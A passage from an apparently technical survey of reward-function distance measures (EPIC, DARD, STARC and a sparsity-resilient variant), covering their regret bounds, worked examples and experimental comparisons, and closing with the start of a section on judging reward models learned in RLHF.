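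The running example has only one state, so canonicalising just subtracts the average reward. The true reward (3, 2, 0) becomes (4/3, 1/3, −5/3) and the proxy (2, 3, 0) becomes (1/3, 4/3, −5/3). With uniform coverage, the correlation is 33/42, or 0.786, and the distance is 0.327. The table gives the distance from (3, 2, 0) to several earlier proxies, and their normalised regrets. Two actions tie for best under the proxy (1, 1, 0), and the first regret column is calculated as if the agent takes the one with the lower true reward.

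| Proxy reward | EPIC distance | Regret of the proxy-optimal policy | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1006, 1004, 1000) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (9, 4, 0) | 0.13 | 0 | 2/9 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.17 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 0.33 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 0.65 | 0 | 8/9 |

The distance ranks these proxies in the same order as their worst-case regret. It does not track the regret of the proxy-optimal policy, since a proxy can be far from the true reward and still have the same optimal policy. For example, the gridworld rewards Path and Cliff have an EPIC distance of 0.27, even though they have the same optimal policy when the agent doesn't slip.

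### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that, if d is the EPIC distance between the true reward and the proxy, the regret of the proxy-optimal policy is at most

16K‖R₀‖₂ · d/(1−γ).

‖R₀‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, weighted by how often each transition is sampled. K is the coverage constant from the earlier bound based on the average error, and it grows the more D under-represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. In the example, uniform coverage again gives K = 3. The root-mean-square of (3, 2, 0) is √(13/3), or 2.08. The bound is 16 × 3 × 2.08 × 0.327, or about 33 per step. The true loss is 1, and no policy can lose more than 3.

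The factor of 16 comes from three steps in the proof, and the example shows where most of the looseness enters:

- The average-error bound, applied to the canonical rewards after rescaling them to size 1, contributes 2K. In the example, undoing the rescaling at this point would give a bound of 4.
- The average difference between the rescaled rewards is at most their root-mean-square difference, which is 2d. This raises the bound to 4.9.
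- Undoing the rescaling multiplies the bound by the size of the canonical true reward. The proof replaces this size by its largest possible value, 4‖R₀‖₂. In the example the actual size is only 1.25, so the bound rises almost sevenfold, to 33.

The bound falls below 3 only if the distance is less than 0.03, which requires a correlation above 0.998. The bound is much looser in larger environments. With 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage of all transitions, K can reach 40,000.

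So the number is of little use for deciding whether a particular proxy is safe. But the theorem shows that regret tends to zero as the distance does, and with uniform coverage this holds for any dynamics, including those of untested environments. Training a policy on the proxy and watching it only provides evidence about the environment used for the test. Skalse and colleagues later proved a bound of the same form, with a different constant, for every change of policy that does not lower the proxy return. A small enough distance therefore also limits the absolute worst-case regret.

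A pseudometric also reduces the work of evaluating many rewards. If consulting the true reward takes a lot of work, a designer can do it once to build a benchmark reward within, for example, 0.05 of the true reward. Any candidate within 0.1 of the benchmark is then within 0.15 of the true reward. Even without a benchmark, the designer can look for clusters of similar rewards among those learned by different methods. Gleave and colleagues argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, though methods that share a flaw could also produce similar rewards.

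The choice of coverage matters because the distance can be small when the designer rarely samples the actions that the proxy-optimal policy takes. Suppose the designer samples action 2 only 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between actions 1 and 3. The true reward (3, 2, 0) and the proxy (2, 3, 0) agree that action 1 is better than action 3, so the distance falls from 0.33 to 0.08. But the proxy-optimal policy always takes action 2, so K rises to 100 and the bound rises to 278. If the designer never samples action 2, the distance is zero, but no K is large enough, so the theorem gives no bound.

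In continuous environments, a policy may follow a path so thin that random sampling has no chance of hitting it. Two rewards could then differ greatly along that path without affecting the distance between them. Gleave and colleagues rule this out by assuming a limit on how fast the rewards can change between neighbouring transitions. The bound then replaces K with a measure of how far the policies' transitions lie from the sampled ones.

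### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives of their own. The first, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), is the Pearson distance between the total returns that two rewards give to a set of complete runs. ERC is easy to calculate, but shaping can distort it if runs start in different states. This is because shaping shifts each run's return by the potential of its starting state. Adding the same large potential to any two rewards at some of the starting states makes them look almost identical, and adding opposite potentials makes them look like opposites.

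The second alternative, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches all the scaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other. Outside small environments, this search needs gradient descent, which may not find the closest version. NPEC's result can also change when the two rewards are swapped.

The first test was PointMass, in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. A reward for being at the centre and a shaped version of it should have a distance of zero. EPIC gave less than 0.001, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while NPEC took over eight hours and training policies instead would have taken about four hours. ERC did better on a simulated hopping robot, where the rewards all had similar shaping. Its distances reflected the similarity between running and backflipping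 in the same direction, while EPIC put all such pairs at about 0.71, the value for unrelated rewards.

### PointMaze and the Mirage reward

A more demanding experiment used rewards learned from data. In PointMaze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models, using the true reward to generate the training data:

- Regression fits the true reward's values directly.
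- Preference learning fits comparisons between short pieces of behaviour.
- Two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) train a reward to tell an expert's behaviour apart from that of a policy that is learning to imitate the expert. One version's reward depends only on states, and the other's depends on actions as well.

They then measured each reward's distance from the true one, using transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture that switches between the two. They also trained new policies on each reward and recorded the true return in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different place. The distances below are multiplied by 1,000, and returns closer to zero are better.

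| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
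| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance separates the two that produce good policies from the two that do not, in both mazes and with all three kinds of coverage. It is less reliable for small differences. For example, the preference reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is, but the policy trained on it did better in the test maze. The experiment is also a fairly easy test, because it compares only four learned rewards, two good and two bad.

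The AIRL rewards looked much better during training. The policies that learned alongside them reached true returns of −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as good as policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards reached only −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the paths the first policies took but wrong in other places, which a new policy explores.

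Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The random policy rarely gets there and the expert almost never does. With random coverage, Mirage therefore appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards do, with a distance of 17.0. Only the mixture gives a large distance, 397, because the expert's actions often take it around the wall and the random actions then make it wander away from the goal.

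The random sample did contain a hint in its confidence intervals. The 95% interval for Mirage ran from 3.5 to 35.2, presumably because the estimate depended on how often the sample happened to include the mirage, whereas the margin of error for each of the four learned rewards was less than 1%.

Policies trained on this reward did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward, so the mirage was evidently easy to find in training. Optimisation drives a policy towards places where the proxy reward is too high, which a fixed sample can miss. A designer who relies on a low EPIC distance therefore has to consider where an optimised policy might go and include those places in the sample.

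Very poor coverage can also make good rewards look bad. In one test, the samples came from a random policy confined to a tiny square that did not contain the goal. The regression reward's distance rose to 705, higher than the 558 for the AIRL reward with actions, while Mirage's distance fell to 0.03.

### Using the dynamics to avoid impossible transitions

To canonicalise a reward, EPIC averages over next states that have no connection to the current state. For a home robot this includes teleporting across the room. A hand-written reward usually has a sensible value for such a transition, but a learned reward has never seen one and its output may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore replaced these averages with ones that use a model of the environment. They call the result the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance,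 or DARD. Its transformed reward is

R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a possible successor of s, S″ is a possible successor of s′, and A is a random action. The last step is the Pearson distance, as before.

Shaping cancels here for much the same reason as in EPIC. The first term inside the brackets leaves γ²Φ(S″), the second leaves −γΦ(S′), and the third removes both. To do this, the third term has to evaluate a transition from S′ to S″, but S″ is a successor of s′ and may not be reachable from S′. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that such transitions are at least much closer to possible ones than those EPIC evaluates.

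They tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher it controls a robotic arm. One hand-written reward, called Feasibility, equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and gives random noise on impossible ones. One version of the regression reward was trained only on real transitions, and the other was also trained on randomly combined states. The table shows distances from the true reward, again multiplied by 1,000, with coverage from a random policy. Returns are measured with the true reward, and higher is better.

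| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Feasibility | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, random combinations | 12.3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 30.9 | 27.3 | 80.4 |
| Regression, real transitions | 28.4 | 690 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

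In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gives the ordinary regression reward a distance of 690 from the true reward, although training on it works at least as well as training on the true reward. If the training data include random combinations, this drops to 14.4, which supports the explanation that impossible transitions inflate the distance. In Reacher, EPIC ranks the preference reward above the regression reward, although the policy trained on the preference reward does far worse. DARD ranks them correctly, but the gap between its distances, 49.7 and 63.5, barely indicates how much the returns differ.

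DARD did badly on PointMaze, where it gave a reward learned by regression a distance of 195, compared with EPIC's 14.8. A single time step there hardly changes the reward, so comparing a transition with its neighbours mostly measures noise in the learned reward. When Wulfe and colleagues made the time steps five times longer, the DARD distance fell to 16.3.

The model of the environment also has to be good, although learned models gave nearly the same distances as accurate ones in most of the tests. A model of road traffic, for example, might never predict a collision because collisions are rare in its training data. Two rewards that differ only on collisions may then look equivalent, unless the sampled transitions include collisions. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment, so it loses EPIC's main advantage.

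### When most transitions are missing from the data

EPIC and DARD both assume that the designer can evaluate each reward on any transition their formulas use. Sometimes the designer has recorded rewards only for observed transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that these may be a small fraction of the possible transitions. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square makes fewer than 400 different transitions, however long it runs.

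If the averages leave out the missing transitions, shaping no longer cancels. For example, an agent might move one position left or right along a line where the true reward is zero everywhere. We shape this reward with a potential equal to the position, using γ = 0.9. The EPIC formula should reduce the shaped reward to zero. With only neighbouring positions in the averages, it instead gives 0.45 for a step from position 4 to 5 and −1.26 for the step back, leaving aside a constant. This makes moving right look better than moving left, although the true reward is the same for both.

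DARD's formula would remove this error if every value it needs were available. But for the step from 4 to 5, it needs the reward for jumping from 3 to 6, which the agent can never do. Without the rewards for impossible jumps, the formula gives 0.57 for the step right and −0.57 for the step left, so some of the false preference remains.

Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the canonical reward so that the result depends less on which transitions the data include. They tested the resulting distance, called the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, in seven domains, including a gridworld, the video game StarCraft II and the medical dataset MIMIC-IV, and report that it is more robust than the earlier distances when data are sparse. In their last experiment, they inferred rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used the distance to identify which agent each reward came from.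 Rewards inferred from the same agent were closer together under the new distance, and those from different agents were further apart. Recognising an agent from its reward is useful for interpreting behaviour, but it is a different task from predicting how much true return a proxy will lose.

### What these distances fail to guarantee

EPIC's regret bound includes the size of the true reward, ‖R₀‖₂, which can be very large even when no policy can affect most of the reward. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that, whatever the dynamics, EPIC does not bound normalised regret. They start with two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, shrink both, and add the same large component to each. They choose this component using S′-redistribution so that it doesn't affect how the rewards rank policies. The two rewards are then almost identical under EPIC but still rank the policies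 in opposite orders.

Adding a coin toss to the running example has the same effect. Suppose there are two states, heads and tails, and the agent is equally likely to start in either and to reach either after any action. The true reward is (3, 2, 0) for the three actions, plus 100 for reaching heads and minus 100 for reaching tails. The proxy has the same coin rewards but gives (−3, −2, 0) for the actions. The coin rewards average zero whatever the agent does, so the proxy-optimal policy always takes action 3 and loses the entire range of 3. But the coin rewards dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is only 0.012. The regret bound is still correct, at about 60 per step. If the coin rewards are ten times larger, the distance falls to 0.0012, while the bound stays at about 60 and the policy still loses the full 3.

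EPIC is meant to compare rewards across environments, and these two rewards agree about most of what matters if the agent can choose how the coin lands. The proxy-optimal policy would then choose heads and action 3, and lose only 3 out of a range of 203. But a designer who knows that the agent cannot control the coin shouldn't use a distance that ignores this.

One step in the proof of EPIC's regret bound also requires the coverage distribution to sample states, actions and next states independently, from the same distributions used for canonicalising, as Skalse and colleagues note. The PointMaze distances used recorded transitions instead, so the proof does not cover them, though the experiments support them.

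Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues observe that DARD's transformation is not potential shaping, because its last term depends on s and s′ together. The transformed reward might therefore rank policies differently from the original, and transforming it a second time can change it again.

They also show that impossible transitions can affect DARD, although it was designed to avoid this. In their example, three states form a loop and every action leads to the next state. Both rewards are zero on the possible transitions, and on the impossible ones each is positive for a different action. All policies have the same return under both rewards, but the DARD distance is positive. This example depends on drawing s and s′ independently. Wulfe and colleagues instead take them from recorded behaviour, in which both rewards would always be zero. The criticism still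 applies to DARD's last term, which can include impossible transitions, such as the jump from 3 to 6, even when all the data are real.

A distance can also be too large. Skalse and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance can be positive between rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. Their proof uses a pair like the earlier one, which swaps the values 1 and 0.5 between two outcomes of the same action. With two states, two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the distance for the earlier pair is 0.36. This is larger than the 0.33 between (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0), even though the regret for the earlier pair is always zero.

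EPIC therefore gives no lower bound on regret, and a designer who rejects every proxy with a large distance may reject some harmless ones. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance could give a lower bound in arbitrary environments. Suppose the agent moves to a random state at every step, whatever it does. If the rewards depend only on the states, all policies have the same return and the regret is zero, however different the rewards are. This explains why a distance that ignores the dynamics can't bound regret from below in every environment. It doesn't justify the distance of 0.36, because those two rewards agree in all environments.

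## Measuring the distance between rewards in a known environment

A designer who knows the environment can remove the parts of each reward that make no difference in that environment before comparing the two. In the coin-toss example, large rewards for heads and tails dominated the EPIC distance, even though the agent could not influence the coin. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) that remove such parts.

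### The procedure

A norm is a measure of a vector's size. The L2 norm is the ordinary length, the L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. A STARC distance uses norms in two of its three steps:

1. Canonicalise both rewards with a linear map that sends a reward, and every other reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, to the same representative.
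2. Divide each canonical reward by its norm, so that its scale no longer matters. If a reward gives every policy the same return, its canonical form is zero, and it stays zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with any norm, or with anything that always stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle.

EPIC and DARD use the same three steps as STARC, but their canonicalisation removes only shaping. STARC also removes S′-redistribution, so it removes exactly the changes that preserve the policy ordering. A STARC distance is therefore zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies identically.

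Skalse and Abate use one version of the STARC distance as their standard, mostly because it is convenient in proofs. It takes the canonical reward with the smallest L2 norm, normalises with the L2 norm, and halves the L2 distance so the result lies between 0 and 1. In the coin-toss example, the rewards for heads and tails average out, which leaves (3, 2, 0) and (−3, −2, 0). These are exact opposites, so the distance is 1, whereas EPIC gave 0.012. The STARC distance is zero for the two rewards that swapped the values 1 and 0.5, which had an EPIC distance of 0.36.

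In the running example, which has only one state, the standard version gives the same result as EPIC with uniform coverage. For (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0), the angle between the canonical rewards is 38.2 degrees and half the L2 distance is 0.327, compared with a normalised worst-case regret of 5/9.

### Two ways to canonicalise

The easier method is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Choose any policy π, keep it fixed, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward in question. The canonical reward is

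c(R)(s, a, s′) = the average over next states S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage of an action. It is how much more return the agent gets by taking action a once and then following π than by following π from the start.

Averaging over next states removes any S′-redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping bonus. For example, suppose the earlier environment has a true reward of zero, potentials of 0 on the left and 10 on the right, and γ = 0.9. After shaping, V is 0 on the left and −10 on the right, whichever policy the designer chose. Moving right earns a reward of 9, so its canonical reward is 9 − 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0. Staying on the right earns −1, so its canonical reward is −1 + 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0.

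Skalse and colleagues add that V may come from a different environment where it is easier to calculate. This works only if the designer first averages the reward over next states in the real environment. Suppose a fair coin pays 100 for heads and −100 for tails. No policy can affect this reward, so the formula should turn it into zero. If the designer skips the averaging and takes V from an environment where the coin always lands heads, the formula gives −100 everywhere.

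The second method picks the reward with the smallest norm among all those that differ from the original only by shaping and S′-redistribution. For the L2 norm, this reward is unique. It is the orthogonal projection of the original reward onto the directions parallel to the occupancy polytope, so it keeps only the part that policies can affect. Skalse and colleagues call this the minimal canonicalisation and note that it leads to tighter regret bounds.

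A designer can calculate VAL exactly by solving one linear equation per state for each reward. In a large environment, the designer can train a neural network to predict V from sampled transitions, which requires a simulator but not the transition probabilities. The minimal canonicalisation does require the probabilities, and it works with vectors of |S|²|A| entries. Skalse and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they judged that it would take too much computation. I think this is too pessimistic for the L2 norm in a small environment, where the calculation reduces to a least-squares problem with one unknown per state. The amount of computation is a more serious objection for other norms and for large environments.

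Nyanhongo and colleagues also object to how much computation VAL needs. Researchers compare rewards directly to avoid training policies, but learning V is also iterative and can take a comparable amount of computation. However, the policy stays fixed while the network learns V, so the designer doesn't have to search for a good policy. Each reward also needs only one V, however many other rewards the designer compares it with.

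A designer who has both rewards and the full transition function could compute the exact worst-case regret with the linear program described earlier, without using a distance. STARC is more useful when only samples are available, or for proving results about many rewards at once. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances of this kind for offline evaluation when a dataset includes the true rewards.

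### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance d. It is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all policies with J₁(π′) ≥ J₁(π),

J₀(π) − J₀(π′) ≤ U · (max J₀ − min J₀) · d(R₀, R₁).

The normalised worst-case regret is then at most U times the distance, so a small distance is sufficient for low regret.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all rewards, some pair of policies with J₁(π′) ≥ J₁(π) satisfies

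J₀(π) − J₀(π′) ≥ L · (max J₀ − min J₀) · d(R₀, R₁).

The worst-case regret is then at least L times the distance, so a small distance is also necessary for low regret. The definition also requires the distance to be zero when all policies are equally good under each reward. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the rewards.

If a distance is not sound, a designer might accept a harmful proxy because it looks close to the true reward. If the distance is not complete, the designer might reject a harmless proxy because it looks far away. EPIC can cause both errors, whereas Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete.

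### Why the angle controls the loss

Both properties follow from the geometry of the occupancy polytope. As before, r₀ and r₁ are the parts of the true and proxy rewards parallel to it, and θ is the angle between them. A move from one policy to another is an arrow between two points of the polytope. The proxy allows the move if the arrow is at most 90° from r₁, and the move loses true return if the arrow is more than 90° from r₀.

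If θ is at most 90 degrees, the permitted move of a given length that loses the most reward under r₀ is perpendicular to r₁. The loss is the move's length times |r₀| sin θ. If the two rewards point in the same direction, sin θ is zero and no permitted move loses any reward under r₀.

For soundness, let D be the greatest distance between any two points of the polytope, and w its width where it is narrowest. No arrow is longer than D, so the loss is at most D|r₀| sin θ. The range of the true return is at least w|r₀|. Dividing gives

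normalised worst-case regret ≤ (D/w) sin θ.

Half the L2 distance in the standard version equals sin(θ/2), and sin θ is at most twice that, so U = 2D/w is large enough. For angles above 90 degrees, the bound still holds because U times the distance exceeds 1 and normalised regret is at most 1.

Completeness requires a permitted move that loses this much, up to a constant. Some ball of diameter b fits inside the polytope. An arrow across the ball, perpendicular to r₁, loses b|r₀| sin θ of true return, while the range of the true return is at most D|r₀|. The normalised worst-case regret is therefore at least (b/D) sin θ. If θ is more than 90 degrees, the agent can instead cross the ball directly against r₀, which raises the proxy return and loses b|r₀| of true return.

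The proof in the paper always uses two policies with equal proxy returns. This fails when the true and proxy rewards are exactly opposite, because policies with equal proxy returns then also have equal true returns. Moving across the ball in the direction opposite to r₀ covers this case.

In the running example, the polytope is an equilateral triangle. Per step, D is 1.41, w is 1.22 and b is 0.82. For an angle of 38.2 degrees, the worst-case regret must lie between 0.36 and 0.71, and its actual value is 0.56.

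VAL is not an orthogonal projection, so the angle between two VAL rewards can differ from θ. Skalse and colleagues show that this distortion and switching norms each change angles by at most a constant factor, so the result extends to the whole family.

### What the constants leave open

All sound and complete distances agree with each other up to constant factors, a relation called bilipschitz equivalence. If d₁ is complete with constant L₁ and d₂ is sound with constant U₂, then

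L₁ · d₁ ≤ normalised worst-case regret ≤ U₂ · d₂,

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping their roles gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their distances are essentially the complete answer to how one should compare rewards, and that nobody should expect to improve on them substantially.

That conclusion is too strong for someone with one particular proxy. Constant factors don't affect whether a sequence of proxies converges to the true reward, but they can determine whether a distance of 0.1 is acceptable and can change which of two proxies looks better. In the running example, VAL subtracts the average reward of the chosen policy π, and every choice of π gives a valid STARC distance. The table shows half the L2 distance from (3, 2, 0) for three choices of π.

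| Policy used in VAL | Distance to (2, 3, 0) | Distance to (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| All actions equally likely | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Always action 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Always action 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The proxy (1, 0, 0) is the closer of the two if π always takes action 1, but it is further away for the other choices of π. Its worst-case regret is larger, at 2/3 compared with 5/9.

The constants can also be very large. Suppose each step is an emergency with probability 1%, whatever the agent does. The true reward is 1 for taking action 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise. The proxy is the same, except that it also gives 0.1 for taking action 1 at ordinary times. The angle between the rewards is less than 6 degrees, and half the L2 distance is 0.05.

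An agent that takes action 1 in emergencies and action 2 otherwise has a proxy return of 0.01 per step. If it swaps the two actions, its proxy return rises to 0.099 but its true return falls from the maximum to zero. The normalised worst-case regret is therefore 1, even though the distance between the rewards is small. The polytope here is a rectangle 99 times as long as it is wide, so D/w is about 99. The distance weights emergencies and ordinary times equally, although emergencies are much rarer.

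Another distance in the family avoids this problem. It divides each canonical reward by the range of its return per step, and then takes the largest difference between corresponding entries. Skalse and colleagues prove that this range is a valid norm for canonical rewards. Applying the three-bracket argument behind the 2ε/(1−γ) bound to the rescaled rewards shows that the normalised worst-case regret is at most twice this distance in every finite environment. In the emergency example the distance is about 45, which is too large for the proxy to count as a close match.

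The next table compares the two versions for several proxies, with (3, 2, 0) as the true reward. Both versions canonicalise by subtracting the average reward.

| Proxy reward | Angle | Half the L2 distance | Twice the range-based distance | Normalised worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 4, 0) | 15° | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 19° | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 38° | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
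| (1, 0, 0) | 41° | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 82° | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1, 1) | none | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1 |

The range-based distance gives a useful guarantee for the first four proxies, whereas EPIC's bound for (2, 3, 0) was eleven times the whole range. But to use the range-based distance, the designer has to find the best and worst policies under both rewards, which is the training most people hoped to avoid.

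The constant proxy in the last row canonicalises to zero, which in the L2 version is at distance 0.5 from every reward that distinguishes between policies. It therefore counts as closer to the true reward than (3, 0, 2), even though an agent optimising it could lose everything.

### The experiment on random environments

Skalse and colleagues tested how well different distances predict regret in small random environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. From any state, an action could lead to about five states on average. The rewards were also random, and about half included random shaping.

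Two random rewards in an environment of this size are almost always nearly perpendicular, so random pairs would include very few small distances. To get a wider range of distances, Skalse and colleagues moved from one reward in each pair towards the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons, which are not all independent because they come from 3,072 random pairs in 192 environments.

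The experiment covered 223 distances, made by combining six treatments of the rewards with various norms. The table gives the correlation with regret for some of them.

| Canonicalisation | Normalisation and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | L2 and L2 | 0.618 |
| EPIC | L2 and L2 | 0.778 |
| DARD | L2 and L2 | 0.782 |
| VAL | L2 and L2 | 0.856 |
| VAL | L1 and L1 | 0.873 |

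A straight-line fit to the EPIC distance would account for about 61% of the variance in regret, and a fit to VAL with L1 norms for about 76%. VAL also did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, and it was less sensitive to a poor choice of norms. When the rewards were normalised, VAL's correlation with regret never fell below 0.70, whereas one choice of norms reduced EPIC's to 0.052. Without normalisation, VAL's correlation was below 0.18.

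The choice of norms accounts for part of the improvement over the original EPIC and DARD. With an L1 normalisation and an L1 distance that weights each transition by its probability, DARD's canonicalisation reached 0.861, slightly better than VAL with L2 norms. The best result, 0.876, came from using the same pair of norms with a variant of VAL that skips the averaging over next states and so is not a STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting by probability has much the same effect as canonicalising for S′-redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions no weight.

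These environments also put EPIC at a disadvantage, because it is designed not to use the dynamics and averaged over all 32 states, most of which the agent could not reach in one step.

For each pair of rewards, the experiment measured how much an optimal policy for one reward loses under the other, in both directions, and averaged the two losses. The theorems instead concern worst-case regret, the loss from the worst move between any two policies, which can be much larger, as it is for the proxy (3, 0, 2). The correlations therefore support using STARC to predict the loss after successful training, for which the theorems give only an upper bound.

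### Sampling noise in Reacher

The theorems assume exact calculations. Skalse and colleagues also tested how well VAL works with sampling in the Reacher environment, which has 11 continuous state variables and 2 action variables. They trained a neural network to estimate V for a random policy, and estimated the norms by averaging over random transitions. The distances were not halved, so they range from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones, with unrelated rewards at 1.41.

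| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 | not known |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 expected |
| Negated true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but their values are far off. Two equivalent rewards came out 0.90 apart, almost half the distance that should separate opposite rewards. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors cannot cancel. That does not explain why the estimate for the negated reward is too low.

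Noise seems to pull all the estimates towards 1.41. This would happen if the network made different errors in V for each reward, because unrelated errors make both similar and opposite rewards look less related than they are. Whatever the cause, a designer can't use these estimates in a regret bound. It would help to include a shaped copy and a negated copy of the true reward as controls, to show what estimates the method gives in that environment when the true distances are 0 and 2. The gap between the second target and the random reward is only 0.12, so even the ranking of two serious candidates could be unreliable.

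### Beyond one finite environment

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. They rely on the fact that any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are each bounded by a constant multiple of the other, which is not true in infinite dimensions. There, a narrow spike like the one in Cross and colleagues' proof can have a large L∞ norm and an arbitrarily small L2 norm, so the choice of norm matters much more. VAL can be estimated in continuous environments, as in Reacher, but the theorems do not cover those estimates.

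A STARC distance also applies to only one transition function and one discount factor. Even a slight change in either can raise the distance between two rewards from 0 to nearly 1, which follows from the results of Skalse and Abate described earlier. Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on dynamics a serious limitation, because the designer can use the dynamics of the environment where the policy will run. This is reasonable for a robot in a factory but less so for a system that people will use in unforeseen ways. Skalse and colleagues also describe distances that ignore the dynamics, but these have only the weaker kind of guarantee that EPIC has.

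Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of regret is demanding. It counts every move that the proxy permits, including moves that no training method would make. Any complete distance must do the same, because it has to be large whenever any permitted move is very harmful. The proxy (3, 0, 2) will therefore be far from the true reward under every complete distance, even if the designer's training reliably finds the optimum. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker criterion could lead to more permissive distances.

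They also list environments with several agents as a direction for future work. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, those agents are part of the environment, and the existing theory applies to the remaining agent. If the other agents adapt, the designer has to consider equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that shaping preserves the game only if each agent's potential depends on the state and not on what the other agents do. Replacing each player's reward in a prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both players' rewards, for example, changes the game, because mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium.

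*ARMS* (2026) gives a condition under which two sets of rewards have the same equilibria. For each agent, with the others' policies fixed, both rewards must rank all possible runs in the same order. This is an equivalence, like those STARC canonicalises for, but it does not measure how far apart two rewards are when the orders differ. It is also weaker than requiring both rewards to rank all policies in the same order. In a single-step task, the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (9, 4, 0) meet the condition, but their STARC distance is 0.13.

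For language models, a simple case is a one-step task in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses this setting and measures a reward model's error as its average squared difference from the true reward, over the prompts and responses used to train the reward model. This measure counts harmless differences. If the reward model rates every response to one prompt 0.3 too high, its squared error on that prompt is 0.09, even though the gaps between the responses' rewards are unchanged.

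VAL would remove this error with little computation. In a one-step task, V is the average reward for responses to a given prompt, so the designer can sample several responses from a fixed policy and subtract their average score. Choosing a suitable norm is harder. There are finitely many responses of limited length, so the theorems still hold, but a norm that counts them all equally would mostly measure how the two rewards score meaningless text. Weighting responses by how often a current model produces them would give more sensible distances, but the constant U could then be enormous, because training may lead the model to responses that it almost never produced before.

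## Judging a reward learned from data

The distances in the last two sections compare a proxy with a true reward that someone can evaluate. A designer who learns a reward from data usually has no such true reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate or compare a language model's responses, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The designer knows how well the reward model predicts judgements on some dataset, and has to decide whether the model is safe to optimise.

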